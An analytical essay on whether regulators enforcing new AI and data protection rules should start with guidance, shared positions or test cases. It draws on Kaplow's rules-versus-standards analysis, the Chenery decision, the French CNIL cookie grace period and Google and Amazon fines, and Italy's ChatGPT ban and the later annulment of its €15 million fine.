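# Guidance, shared positions and enforcement in new AI rules: which should come first

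## The choice a regulator faces when a rule is new

Laws on artificial intelligence usually state their main duties in broad terms, such as taking reasonable care, keeping risks at an acceptable level or putting adequate safeguards in place. When the law takes effect, nobody can say exactly what these duties involve. Legislators write this way partly because the technology changes faster than they can amend the law, and partly because they can agree on vague words more easily than on precise ones. The regulator, the public body in charge of applying the law, and ultimately the courts then have to decide what the words mean. The regulator can publish its interpretation and give companies time to adjust. It can also bring a case early so that the outcome shows other companies what the law requires. Data protection authorities and financial regulators faced this problem before the first AI laws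 existed, and much of the thinking about it comes from their experience.

A new law might require every company that offers a public chatbot to maintain adequate safeguards against dangerous answers. One company uses a second model to screen each answer before the user sees it. A competitor has no such filter, but it trained its model to refuse dangerous requests and hired outside specialists to test it before release. Experts disagree about whether that is enough. Then the regulator receives a complaint about the competitor. If the regulator opens a case, the competitor may be fined for failing to meet a standard that did not exist when it designed the product. If the regulator first spends a year working out what "adequate" means, people will keep using a chatbot that may be unsafe.

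### Guidance, shared positions, test cases and delays

Guidance is a regulator's published explanation of how it interprets a rule. It usually does not bind anyone. A company may depart from it and argue in court that the regulator has misread the law, and the regulator may change its mind. In the United States, the staff who write guidance often speak only for themselves (Brummer, Yadav and Zaring, *Regulation by Enforcement*, 2023).

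A shared position is a common interpretation of a rule that several regulators adopt together, or that regulators work out with industry and experts. Its text may be identical to what one regulator would have published alone, but more bodies support it. A chatbot company active in ten countries gains little from one authority's guidance if the other nine may interpret the word "adequate" differently.

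A test case is an enforcement action that a regulator brings partly to settle what an unclear rule means. It might settle whether the law requires a company to run a filter at all, whereas most enforcement concerns facts, such as whether the company ran the filter it advertised. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) faced an unclear rule when companies were giving favoured analysts early word of their earnings, and nobody was sure whether that broke insider trading law. According to a 2001 statement quoted by Brummer et al., the SEC considered bringing a series of test cases, then decided to write a general rule after public comment. Critics use the term "regulation by enforcement" when an agency makes policy through lawsuits, orders and settlements where it could have written general rules. They appeal to fair notice, the principle that people may be punished only for breaking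 a rule whose meaning they could have known beforehand.

People often confuse two further tools that delay enforcement, the grace period and the postponement. During a grace period the duty already applies, but the regulator has announced that it will not punish some or all breaches for a stated time. A postponement changes the law so that the duty begins later. A chatbot company with no safeguards therefore breaks the law during a grace period but not during a postponement. Where the law allows private claims, its users may be able to sue during a grace period despite the regulator's announcement. A regulator can often declare a grace period by itself but needs the legislature for a postponement.

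A regulator can also bring no cases and say nothing. Urska Velikonja's *Accountability for Nonenforcement* (2018) describes how this works in the United States. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 Supreme Court ruling, courts presume that they may not review an agency's decision not to act on a breach. They are more willing to review a publicly declared policy of general non-enforcement, and judges blocked one of President Obama's immigration programmes on the ground that it worked like a rule and should have gone through public comment. An agency that supervises only a few firms can avoid that risk by telling them privately. American law therefore gives regulators a reason to keep non-enforcement quiet, which leaves the public and smaller competitors unsure whether a rule will be enforced.

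### The order in which a regulator can use them

A regulator that starts with guidance publishes its interpretation of the rule, gives companies a fair chance to act on it, and then takes action against those that ignored it. This commits the regulator to an interpretation when it knows least about how the products work. Starting with a shared position gives everyone a single answer but adds a round of negotiation. The people the law protects wait longer, and the strictest participant may have to settle for less than it wanted.

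A regulator that starts with a test case normally opens with an information request, a formal demand for documents or answers, and ends with a decision or settlement that it may later use to write guidance. The regulator learns a great deal about one company. That company pays for lawyers, and perhaps a fine, while its competitors learn from the outcome what the law means.

Mixed orders are also common. A legislature can bring duties into force on one date and the power to fine on a later one, or a regulator can declare a grace period and use it to collect information, talk to companies and publish guidance. Companies then have a legal reason to prepare, while an honest mistake carries little penalty. But a company willing to take the risk can put off complying until the penalties start, unless the regulator can later punish violations from that period.

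### Rules, standards and the number of times a law applies

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the standard account of when it is worth settling a law's meaning in advance. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is set. The content of a rule, such as "no faster than 90 kilometres an hour", is set before people act, while that of a standard, such as "no faster than is reasonable", is set afterwards, when a judge or an official decides a case. Either can be simple or elaborate. A speed limit that varies with weather, vehicle and time of day is still a rule, since drivers can look it up beforehand. The common complaint that rules are crude is therefore often about simple rules, and a more detailed rule would answer it.

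The costs fall at different moments. To write a rule, the lawmaker has to find out in advance what the right conduct is, and that is expensive. A standard is cheap to write, but every company has to work out for itself what a future judge would want, and every judge has to reason from the beginning. Let *R* be the cost of writing the rule and *S* the smaller cost of writing the standard. Let *r* be the cost of applying the rule on one occasion, *s* the larger cost of applying the standard, and *n* the number of occasions. The rule is cheaper overall when

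*R* + *nr* < *S* + *ns*, that is, when *n* > (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*).

Suppose a regulator can either require chatbots to have "adequate" safeguards or write a precise rule saying what those safeguards are. In this invented example, working out the precise rule costs the regulator $2 million, while leaving the word vague costs it almost nothing. Each company would spend $10,000 following the precise rule or $60,000 on advice about the vague word. The two approaches cost the same in total if 40 companies offer chatbots. With 15 companies, the vague word costs $900,000 in total and the precise rule costs $2.15 million. With 400, the vague word costs $24 million and the precise rule costs $6 million, because under the vague word 400 companies pay for much the same research.

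Whether it is cheaper to answer a question beforehand or afterwards depends on how often the same situation recurs. A question that comes up once in a decade is not worth answering beforehand. Cost is not the only consideration, since some companies will guess rather than buy advice. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule whose content they can discover than with a standard that gets its content after they have acted.

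A regulator that must enforce a word like "adequate" is working with a standard. Guidance can explain part of what the standard requires in advance, so it works much like a rule, though it isn't binding. A test case leaves the meaning to be settled when the case is decided. Once other companies and judges follow that decision, it works as a rule for everyone who comes later, and only the first defendant is judged without that clarification. AI complicates the choice because an explanation is useful only for the occasions that arise before it goes out of date. A detailed description of good safeguards that lasts nine months may not be worth writing, even in a market with many companies.

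### The Chenery decision

Kaplow asks which method is better. American courts have mostly left that judgement to the agencies, relying on the US Supreme Court's ruling in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). A 1935 law let the SEC approve reorganisations of utility companies if they were "fair and equitable". While the SEC was considering plans for one such company, Federal Water Service Corporation, the company's officers and directors bought its preferred shares on the open market. They hid nothing and committed no fraud, and no statute, regulation or court decision forbade the purchases. Under the plan, the shares would have become more than a tenth of the new company's common stock. The SEC refused to allow this and made the buyers give up the shares for what they had paid plus interest.

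The case reached the Supreme Court twice. In 1943 the justices rejected the order because the SEC had relied on principles it attributed to earlier court decisions that did not contain them. The SEC reconsidered, reached the same result based on its own experience and the purposes of the 1935 law, and won in 1947. Justice Murphy's opinion held that the choice between making a general rule and deciding a single case lies mainly with the agency. He gave three situations in which an agency needs to decide case by case: it could not have foreseen the problem, it does not yet have enough experience to turn a tentative view into a rule, or the problem varies too much for a general rule to cover. He answered the objection that the buyers could not have known by saying that every first decision on a question applies retroactively, and that courts should weigh the harm this does against the harm of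 letting a result stand that defeats the law's purpose.

Murphy also wrote that the agency should fill gaps in the law by general rules as far as possible, though this gets less attention than the freedom he granted. Justice Jackson, in dissent, thought that freedom far too wide. He mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's experience with a problem that was new to the agency. His more serious objection was that the SEC had expressly declined to make a general rule against such purchases, so future directors still could not know whether they were allowed to buy. A decision like that is unfair to the people it surprises, and it does not give others the clarity that might excuse the unfairness.

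In *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"*, Lawson and Postell (2023) argue that later courts have read *Chenery II* too broadly. Only four justices signed the opinion, a fifth agreed with the result alone, two dissented and two took no part. Lawson and Postell want courts to presume that agencies may not make new law in cases that take away someone's property. They concede that a litigant who put their constitutional argument directly to a court today would have almost no chance. The Supreme Court could have revisited the matter in 2025 in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*, a dispute about tobacco products, but it declined to decide whether the agency should have set its standards by general rule. It did examine whether the agency's refusals matched its earlier guidance, and found that they matched well enough. Courts can thus judge an agency's decisions against its own guidance,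 even when that guidance isn't binding.

### What speaks for and against making policy through cases

Brummer, Yadav and Zaring accept that regulation by enforcement is mostly lawful in the United States and ask when it is wise. Its clearest advantage is speed. An agency can file a suit without the drafting, economic analysis and public consultation that a general rule requires. The suit begins to work at once, because other firms may stop the disputed practice the day they read about it. An agency can also sue to stop a visible harm when no rule exists yet or nobody can foresee a rule's effects. If the agency is mistaken, the effects are narrower than those of a bad general rule. A prominent suit signals that someone is watching the market.

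Each advantage has a drawback, and the three authors spend more pages on the drawbacks. An American agency that writes a rule has to study the industry, estimate costs and answer the comments it receives. In a lawsuit the evidence concerns one defendant's conduct. Outsiders may file briefs, but neither the judge nor the agency has to respond to them, so a question that matters to the whole industry may never come up. Speed has a drawback too, since a weak case can freeze lawful business for as long as it lasts. Legitimacy suffers when the agency seems to pick defendants who cannot afford to fight, an accusation made about some of the American lawsuits over crypto-assets. The authors distinguish using lawsuits to fill a gap in an existing body of law from using them where no such law exists, and think the second use much harder to defend.

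They also warned that courts might respond to overreach by cutting back agencies' powers in general. They were thinking partly of *Chevron*, the 1984 decision that told judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Hickman, Pierce and Walker (2026) report in *Summer 2026 Update*, a supplement to their textbook, that the Supreme Court has since overturned *Chevron* and also *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that protected the heads of independent agencies from dismissal at will. Wildermuth (2026) sees the recent decisions as part of a broader project to reshape how courts judge agencies. Agencies have lost power, as they warned, but there is less evidence that overreach was the reason, because agencies that had written rules lost power along with those that had sued. The case that ended *Chevron* concerned a fishing-boat regulation that an agency had made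 with public comment, and the dispute over *Humphrey's Executor* concerned a president's power to dismiss officials.

Brummer and his co-authors conclude that an agency should act early on a disputed practice, before a market develops around it, and should use enforcement only as a last resort, after explaining what it expects. These recommendations are in tension because an agency can follow both only if it issues guidance very early, when it has the least information.

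### The case for waiting and the case for acting early

Those who want the regulator to wait before enforcing a new rule appeal first to fair notice. They argue that a company that tried in good faith to meet an unclear duty does not deserve a fine for guessing wrong. Waiting also gives the regulator time to learn, and gives practices it can endorse time to emerge. Another concern is that enforcement may keep firms out of the activity. In *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement*, Dari‐Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2024) model firms that can comply with a regulation, break it or stay out, and find that raising the rate of compliance can leave society worse off even where deterrence was too weak to begin with. They do not model unclear rules in particular, but a firm that cannot tell what compliance means has an added reason to stay out, and enforcement statistics do not count the products it never launches.

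The case for acting early starts with the people who are exposed to harm in the meantime. Jeff Sovern, in *Is "regulation by enforcement" a pretext for less enforcement?*, points out that making a general rule takes years and a lot of public money, which is hard to justify if one company is causing the harm. The US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has worked for more than eighty years with little more than the words "unfair" and "deceptive", which it has defined largely through cases. Sovern adds that the economy still grew, though that is weak evidence for any one legal method. When he wrote, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises American lenders, had said that it would not base enforcement on guidance. An agency that gives up guidance as a warning, and also accepts that it may not sue without a warning, will bring very few cases. Sovern suspected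 that this was the aim.

Waiting can also change the law in practice. Velikonja compares a large, sudden drop in enforcement to a change in the rules made without the public reasons such a change would require. She notes that under President Reagan, enforcement at the US agencies for the environment, workplace safety and equal employment fell by seventy percent or more, while the statutes remained law.

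## Cookie consent in France: a grace period tested in court

In 2019 two French privacy groups went to court against the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The CNIL had announced that it would issue guidance and consult the industry before it punished anyone for a common way of getting consent for cookies. Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, and advertisers use many of them to recognise the same person on other sites. The groups argued, in a complaint close to Velikonja's, that a regulator that promises not to punish a practice has in effect changed the law. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had to decide whether the CNIL could lawfully delay punishment in this way.

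### The CNIL's plan

Since 2009 EU law has required websites to get visitors' consent before storing most cookies, and the French version of this rule has not changed in substance since 2011. What counted as consent was less clear. In December 2013 the CNIL advised that visitors who saw a cookie banner and kept browsing had consented. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators later applied to AI chatbots, took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires consent to be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and given by a statement or a clear affirmative act. Scrolling down a page hardly fits that definition, and the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national authorities agree shared positions, had expressly ruled it out.

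In *Online targeted advertisement* (2019), an action plan published on 28 June, the CNIL accepted that its 2013 advice no longer matched the law. It nevertheless left the advice in place for another 12 months, during which it would continue to accept browsing as consent. The CNIL was under pressure from privacy groups, which had filed collective complaints, and from advertising companies, which wanted to know what the GDPR required of them. Marketing accounted for 21% of all complaints in 2018. The CNIL promised new guidelines in July, followed by working sessions with publishers, advertisers and civil society on a recommendation about practical matters such as how a banner should ask for consent.

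The CNIL adopted the guidelines on 4 July. They replaced the 2013 advice, and under them continuing to browse, scrolling or using an app was not valid consent. In a press release on 18 July, the CNIL said the grace period would now end six months after it published the recommendation, which it expected to do in the first quarter of 2020. Its length was therefore no longer fixed and depended on how long the drafting took.

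The grace period covered only what the old advice had allowed. The CNIL would go on checking that sites asked for consent before storing cookies and let visitors withdraw it easily. The CNIL said companies that had followed the 2013 advice needed time to adapt because the European Convention on Human Rights requires changes in the law to be foreseeable.

### The privacy groups' argument

The groups, La Quadrature du Net and Caliopen, sued on 29 July 2019. They argued that no statute allowed the CNIL to leave breaches of data protection law unpunished for a period. They also argued that the plan violated the rights to privacy and data protection, and that it made the law less foreseeable, contrary to the CNIL's own principle.

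They also asked for an emergency suspension, because a judgment on the merits might not come until the grace period was over. In the Conseil d'État's *Ordonnance du 14 août 2019* (2019), a single judge refused. The full hearing was only weeks away, on 30 September, and in his view the CNIL was merely keeping its 2013 position for a limited time. He did not decide whether the plan was lawful.

### The ruling of 16 October 2019

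The CNIL first argued that the case was inadmissible, but the Conseil d'État (2019) disagreed. Under French case law, people with a direct interest can challenge a regulator's published position if the position is likely to have significant effects or aims to change how its audience behaves. The CNIL had told companies how it would use its power to punish, which would affect both them and their users. The two groups could sue because they existed to defend privacy and freedom online.

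A regulator that announces its leniency is therefore easier to sue, in France as in the United States. If the CNIL had announced nothing and opened no cases, the groups would have had to complain about individual websites and contest each refusal to act.

The judges then held that the CNIL has wide discretion over sanctions, both when it decides whether to open a case and when it responds to complaints. It may weigh how serious a breach is, when and in what context it happened, and all the public interests it is responsible for. It may also publish the policy it intends to follow. It therefore needed no special statutory power to declare a grace period.

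The court then reviewed the policy itself, but only for a manifest error of assessment. Under this test, judges ask whether a choice was plainly wrong, not whether they would have made it themselves. They found no such error. The plan aimed to have every company comply by summer 2020, and companies needed new technical ways of collecting consent, which the CNIL was helping to work out. In the meantime, the CNIL would still check that sites asked before storing cookies, let in visitors who refused, and offered an easy way to withdraw consent.

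Finally, the judges rejected the argument based on privacy rights. The CNIL could still punish especially serious violations during the grace period, and it had set a reasonable deadline for everyone. The judges added that using the CNIL's power to punish would not have brought compliance any sooner.

They cited no evidence for that last claim. It is plausible for the market as a whole, since the CNIL could have fined only a few sites, and each could have pointed to the 2013 advice in its defence. But the judgment does not address deterrence, and a fine on one large website might have led many smaller ones to comply.

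The court also did not address the time companies had already had. EU legislators adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and delayed its application for two years so that companies could adapt, and its preamble says existing uses of data should comply within those two years. By granting more time on its own initiative, the CNIL in effect extended a deadline that EU legislators had set. It did so after stating in its own guidelines that continued browsing was not consent, although an authority is normally expected to follow its own rules. The court considered the plan's effect on privacy rights but not whether a national authority may lengthen an EU transition period.

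The companies can fairly reply that French websites had spent those two years under official advice that continued browsing was enough to show consent. That is a reason not to fine them, but it doesn't excuse the CNIL, which could have withdrawn the advice in 2016 or 2017 and let companies adjust before the GDPR applied. The delay harmed users, because sites went on treating their scrolling as agreement.

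### The ban on cookie walls

Nine trade associations, representing advertisers, publishers and online shops among others, also sued the CNIL in September 2019. They mainly challenged its position on cookie walls, which block visitors from a site unless they accept cookies. The CNIL had written in its July guidelines that consent is valid only if people suffer no major disadvantage when they refuse, and had cited the European Data Protection Board's view that cookie walls breach the GDPR.

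In *Association des agences-conseils en communication et autres* (2020), decided on 19 June, the Conseil d'État allowed the CNIL to report the Board's opinion, which has no binding force. But it held that the CNIL could not use a guidance document to derive a general and absolute ban from the single requirement that consent be free. The court annulled the paragraph containing the ban and upheld everything else the associations had attacked. Sites still had to identify the companies that stored cookies and explain each purpose, and refusing had to be as easy as accepting.

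According to its press release, the court did not decide whether cookie walls are lawful. The Conseil d'État (2020) described guidelines as "soft law", which creates no rights or duties but strongly influences what businesses do. The limit on guidelines matters because a website owner who reads that a practice is forbidden, in a document that also mentions sanctions, will probably stop it whether or not the law forbids it.

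The reasoning behind the annulment is fuller in the opinion of Alexandre Lallet, the court's *rapporteur public*, who advises the judges in open court on how to decide a case. In *Association des agences conseil en communication et autres*, Lallet (2020) noted that Article 7 of the GDPR requires authorities to take the greatest account of whether a service depends on consent to data uses that it doesn't need. The European Parliament had wanted to ban such conditions outright, but the final text does not. The European authorities had once called cookie walls "rarely legitimate", and moved to a complete ban in May 2020 although the law had not changed.

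Lallet would have judged each cookie wall by whether users had a reasonable alternative. A public body that offers the only online route to an administrative procedure should never use one, while a commercial site with competitors usually may. He thought the CNIL should only have recommended that sites avoid cookie walls.

In a footnote, Lallet went further and suggested that EU law on the question was too imprecise for the CNIL to punish anyone over it until the EU's Court of Justice had clarified it. He found it very hard to see how a question could be doubtful enough to need that court and still clear enough for a company to have foreseen the answer. He admitted that a larger panel of judges would have to settle the point, and the judgment does not address it. If courts accepted his argument, a regulator could hardly ever use a fine to settle a seriously disputed question. Justice Murphy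 took nearly the opposite view in *Chenery II*. But Lallet's objection concerns sanctions. The CNIL can also order a company to comply without fining it, and a test case over such an order would settle the meaning of the law at a much lower cost to the defendant.

The ruling left website owners with less certainty than before. Freshfields' *France's supreme administrative court partially annuls the CNIL's cookie guidelines* pointed out that the judges had struck down the instrument without ruling on the ban itself, while the Board's new guidelines still rejected cookie walls. AdExchanger's *The CNIL Can't Legally Forbid Cookie Walls Under GDPR* reported that the Dutch authority prohibited them and the Austrian one accepted them if visitors had some choice. The French judges saw no need to send the Court of Justice any of the 13 questions the trade associations had proposed, so there was no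 EU-wide answer. The Board's shared position could not settle the matter, because it bound neither the French court nor the websites.

The ruling also weakened part of the October 2019 judgment. The court had accepted the grace period partly because the CNIL would keep checking that people who refused cookies could still use a site. Eight months later, the same two chambers held that the CNIL could not use its guidelines to set a general rule requiring sites to allow this.

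### When the grace period ended

The CNIL had published a draft recommendation for comment on 14 January 2020. On the day of the cookie wall ruling, the CNIL announced that the final version would come after September, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *French Highest Administrative Court Partially Annuls CNIL Cookie Guidelines*. It adopted the recommendation and revised guidelines on 17 September 2020 and published them on 1 October. Companies then had until 1 April 2021 to comply.

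The CNIL announced a 12-month grace period, but it lasted 21 months. The judges who approved it in 2019 had expected full compliance by summer 2020. The trade associations' lawsuit caused at most part of the delay, because the CNIL had already missed its first-quarter target when the court ruled. By April 2021, nearly three years had passed since the GDPR took effect.

The long drafting did produce guidance that lasted. The CNIL's *Recommandation proposant des modalités pratiques de mise en conformité* (2026) is the same document, with amendments from December 2025 on consent that covers several devices at once. In Kaplow's terms, the cost of writing it has been spread over more than five years and a very large number of websites.

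### Fines during the grace period

On 7 December 2020, almost four months before the grace period ended, the CNIL fined Google €100 million (€60 million for the American company and €40 million for its Irish subsidiary) and Amazon €35 million. According to the CNIL's *Deliberation of the Restricted Committee n° SAN-2020-012 of 7 December 2020* (2020), when inspectors opened google.fr on 16 March 2020, the site stored seven cookies on their device before they had clicked anything. Google confirmed that four of them were for advertising. The banner at the foot of the page was a reminder about privacy rules and did not mention cookies. After the inspectors switched off personalised advertising, at least one advertising cookie kept sending information to Google.

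Google argued that the rules were unstable and that the CNIL had promised companies time to adapt, so a fine would punish it under a law it could not have foreseen. The CNIL's Restricted Committee, which decides on sanctions, rejected this. The duty to obtain prior consent came from the statute and had not changed since 2011. The CNIL had treated Google's practices as unlawful in both its 2013 advice and its 2019 guidelines, and it had punished similar conduct in 2016 and 2017. Its July 2019 press release had listed prior consent among the duties it would go on enforcing. The grace period protected sites that stored cookies when a visitor scrolled past a banner, but Google had stored them before the visitor did anything.

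The Amazon case rested on similar facts. CNIL staff checked Google's and Amazon's French sites between December 2019 and May 2020. Dechert's *French Regulator Imposes Record-Breaking Fines on Google and Amazon* (2021) reports that both sites stored advertising cookies automatically when a visitor arrived.

Google also claimed that only the Irish authority could act against it. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on its cross-border cases, and Google's European headquarters are in Dublin. The CNIL replied that it could act alone because the cookie duty comes from an older EU directive on electronic communications, which has no such system.

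Breaking the rule was profitable. Google did not disclose its French advertising revenue when the CNIL asked for it, so the committee used public figures to estimate roughly that France contributed between €580 million and €640 million to the annual net profit of Google's parent company. Not all of that came from cookies, but the fine was less than a fifth of one year's French profit.

### Fines after the grace period

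In 2020 the Restricted Committee did not examine whether visitors to google.fr could refuse cookies as easily as accept them, because the case had reached it before the grace period ended. But in February 2021 the CNIL's secretary general warned Google in a letter that it should put an "I refuse" button next to the "I accept" button. According to the CNIL's *Deliberation of the restricted committee No. SAN-2021-023 of 31 December 2021* (2021), users complained in March and April about how Google let them refuse cookies, and staff inspected google.fr and youtube.com on 1 June, two months after the grace period ended.

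On 31 December 2021 the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. Taylor Wessing's *Cookies* (2022) adds that both had three months to correct this or pay €100,000 for each day of delay. Google had asked the CNIL to wait for the court's decision on its appeal against its earlier fine, but the CNIL's committee refused.

By then Google would have found it much harder to claim surprise. The CNIL had written the rule on refusal into its July 2019 guidelines, and the Conseil d'État had upheld it in June 2020. Google had also had six months to act on the final recommendation and a letter listing the changes it had to make. The CNIL came close to the sequence that Brummer and his co-authors recommend, and the process took two and a half years from the first guidelines to the fine.

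### Whether punishing earlier would have worked

The Google case offers some evidence on the court's claim that sanctions would not have brought compliance sooner. The CNIL gave Google its report proposing a fine on 12 August 2020. Google began introducing a new cookie notice on 17 August, and by 10 September it had stopped storing the four advertising cookies on arrival. The committee considered the new notice still unclear, but Google corrected it after the CNIL threatened a daily penalty. By June 2021, a published rule and a direct letter had not been enough to get Google to comply on the refusal button, which the grace period covered.

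This is only limited evidence against the court's claim, because Google had the resources to rebuild its banner in weeks and had broken a duty that nobody seriously disputed. A small publisher that relied on an outside supplier might have had no compliant banner to install in 2019, before the CNIL and the industry had worked out what a good one looked like.

Many organisations still had not complied when the grace period ended. The CNIL's *Cookies and tracking devices* records 20 orders to comply in May 2021 and 40 more in July. These figures do not give a compliance rate, because the CNIL chose whom to check. To measure the effect of the grace period, researchers would have to check the same sample of sites before July 2019 and after April 2021, then compare the change with the change in a country whose regulator had started fining at once.

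## AI chatbots under European data protection law: an Italian fine and a shared opinion

Unlike the French cookie cases, disputes about chatbots fall mostly under the GDPR, so the lead authority rule applies. For a company with its main EU establishment in Ireland, the lead is the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC). Other authorities can object to the DPC's draft decisions, but they normally cannot fine the company on their own. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so every national regulator may act for people in its own country.

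OpenAI was in that position when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The EU's AI Act was still a draft, and the GDPR does not mention language models. Regulators had to work out whether a company may train a model on personal data copied from the web, what duties it has to the people whose data it uses, and whether the finished model still contains that data. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, started with an order against OpenAI and later fined it. Most other authorities looked for a common answer first, and Ireland eventually asked the European Data Protection Board for a formal opinion.

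### The Italian ban and what OpenAI changed

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante's president used urgent powers to ban OpenAI temporarily from processing the data of people in Italy. According to PPC Land (2026), an advertising industry news site, the grounds were the leak and doubts about OpenAI's legal basis, the information it gave users and its age checks. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy.

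OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April, and its managers spoke to the Garante's board by video two days later. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out seven measures that OpenAI had to take by 30 April for the ban to be suspended. Some protected people who might never have used ChatGPT. OpenAI had to publish a notice telling them how it trained its models. It also had to give them a way to object to the use of their data and to correct false statements about them, or to have the data erased if correction was technically impossible. Users had to see a privacy notice before they signed up, be able to object to training on their conversations, and state their age so that OpenAI could turn minors away.

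The remaining measure concerned the legal basis for training. The GDPR permits the use of personal data only on one of six grounds. The Garante told OpenAI to stop relying on its contract with users and to choose between consent and legitimate interest. Legitimate interest lets a company use data without consent if its purpose is lawful, it needs the data for that purpose, and the interests of the people affected do not outweigh its own.

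OpenAI also had until 15 May to run an information campaign in the Italian media and until 31 May to submit a plan for real age verification. ChatGPT was back in Italy on 28 April, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026).

Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) that OpenAI made these changes because a regulator forced it to. The dates support this, since OpenAI introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks of the ban. He also credits the European investigations with pushing OpenAI to set up in Europe. That is harder to show because OpenAI had incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban, though the investigations may have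 sped up its later steps.

### The €15 million fine

The Garante investigated for another year and a half. It opened sanction proceedings on 26 January 2024 and heard OpenAI in April. Its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024) fined the company €15 million and ordered a new information campaign. The Garante announced both penalties in a press release on 20 December (Garante Privacy, 2024).

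The Garante found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 leak to it and could not show that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before training began. It also found that the privacy policy was inadequate, that OpenAI had no proper system for checking users' ages, and that the company had never run the media campaign due in May 2023.

Even if the fine had survived, it would have settled less of the law than one might expect from such a famous case. Companies have to report most data leaks within 72 hours and choose a legal basis before they use personal data, and neither duty was new or obscure in 2022. The dispute was over whether legitimate interest can justify training on data copied from the web. The Garante could fault OpenAI without settling that question, because OpenAI had not chosen a legal basis beforehand. On most points, OpenAI therefore had a weak claim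 that it lacked fair notice, though it did argue that the Garante had punished it over the media campaign without a sufficiently definite rule.

OpenAI had a stronger complaint about the amount. A spokesperson, quoted in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, said the fine was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue in the period, which implies revenue of a little over €750,000. The CNIL's first cookie fine on Google was small compared with the company's French profits. Christakis thought the findings were difficult to contest, but he also questioned the fine, which was not far below the €20 million penalty against Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that critics accuse of mass surveillance.

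OpenAI challenged the decision in the Court of Rome, and under Italian law the filing automatically suspended the media campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million, which it did in May.

### Why the Court of Rome annulled the fine

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision in full. OpenAI had raised ten objections, but Judge Damiana Colla ruled only on competence, meaning which authority had the power to act. She did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR or whether the fine was too high.

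The DPC formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante opened its proceedings and more than eight months before it imposed the fine. The GDPR does not expressly cover a company that gains an EU establishment while another authority's case is under way.

The judge filled that gap with Opinion 8/2019, which the European Data Protection Board had adopted in July 2019 at the request of the French and Swedish authorities. Under that opinion, a company from outside Europe that creates a main establishment during proceedings gets a single lead authority, and the authority that began the case must transfer it unless it has already taken a final decision. The judge held that the Garante had opened its case lawfully but had taken no final decision by 15 February 2024, so it should have sent the file to the DPC in Dublin at once and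 worked with it from then on.

The Garante had sent Ireland the part of the file on continuing violations and kept the part on those it considered finished. It argued that the law in force when a violation was committed determines who may punish it, and that no lead authority existed at the time. It also relied on a paragraph of the 2019 opinion in which the Board wrote that the questions "mainly" concerned continuing violations.

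Judge Colla read that word the other way, reasoning that if the opinion mainly concerned continuing violations, it also covered others. In her view, the Board had only observed that an establishment is more likely to change while a violation continues. She rejected the argument about the law in force because the facts had changed but the law had not. She also objected that the Garante's approach would make judges decide whether a violation had ended, which is part of the merits, before they knew whether the authority was allowed to bring the case. Several authorities could then each end up handling part of a single incident.

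The judge also noted that other authorities investigating OpenAI had transferred their files to Ireland. None of the GDPR's exceptions applied. These let a national authority keep a case that affects people only in its own country, take provisional measures in an emergency, or act if the lead authority declines to. ChatGPT's launch affected the whole of Europe, and a fine is not a provisional measure.

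She described the 2019 opinion as soft law, yet it determined the outcome of a €15 million case in Rome by removing an authority's power to punish. The Conseil d'État had been more cautious about soft law when it ruled on cookie walls.

### Whether anyone can still judge the launch

Lawyers disagree about what happens to the allegations. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take them up. In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Christakis and the data protection lawyer Giulio Monga argue that the case may have ended altogether. An authority becomes the lead because a company has an establishment in its country, and they doubt that this gives Ireland power over conduct that ended before the establishment existed. The judgment does not explain how it could.

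The unreported leak is the clearest example. The 72 hours for reporting it ran out before OpenAI had incorporated its Irish subsidiary (PPC Land, 2026). If Christakis and Monga are right, Italy may no longer punish that failure, and Ireland never had the power to. The Board had chosen the final decision as its cut-off partly to reduce the risk that no authority would consider itself in charge.

The gap may exist, but it is unproven. The 2019 opinion requires any pending case to be transferred to the new lead authority, which then continues it. This suggests that the Board thought the new authority could decide the case, but the Board was mostly thinking of ongoing violations. Christakis and Monga want the EU's Court of Justice to settle the point.

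They also worry that the Court of Rome's reasoning gives companies an incentive to set up an EU establishment when a fine is near. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment, faces a dozen parallel investigations. If it created an establishment a month before an authority was due to fine it, the court's reasoning would defeat that fine and all the other pending cases. A letterbox office would not be enough, because the GDPR requires real activity through stable arrangements. But a growing company usually needs a European office anyway and can choose when to open it.

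A single judge issued the judgment at first instance, and the Garante could appeal to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court. As of early December 2026, neither an appeal nor an Irish decision on ChatGPT's launch appears to be public. According to PPC Land, Canadian regulators did reach the merits, finding in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start.

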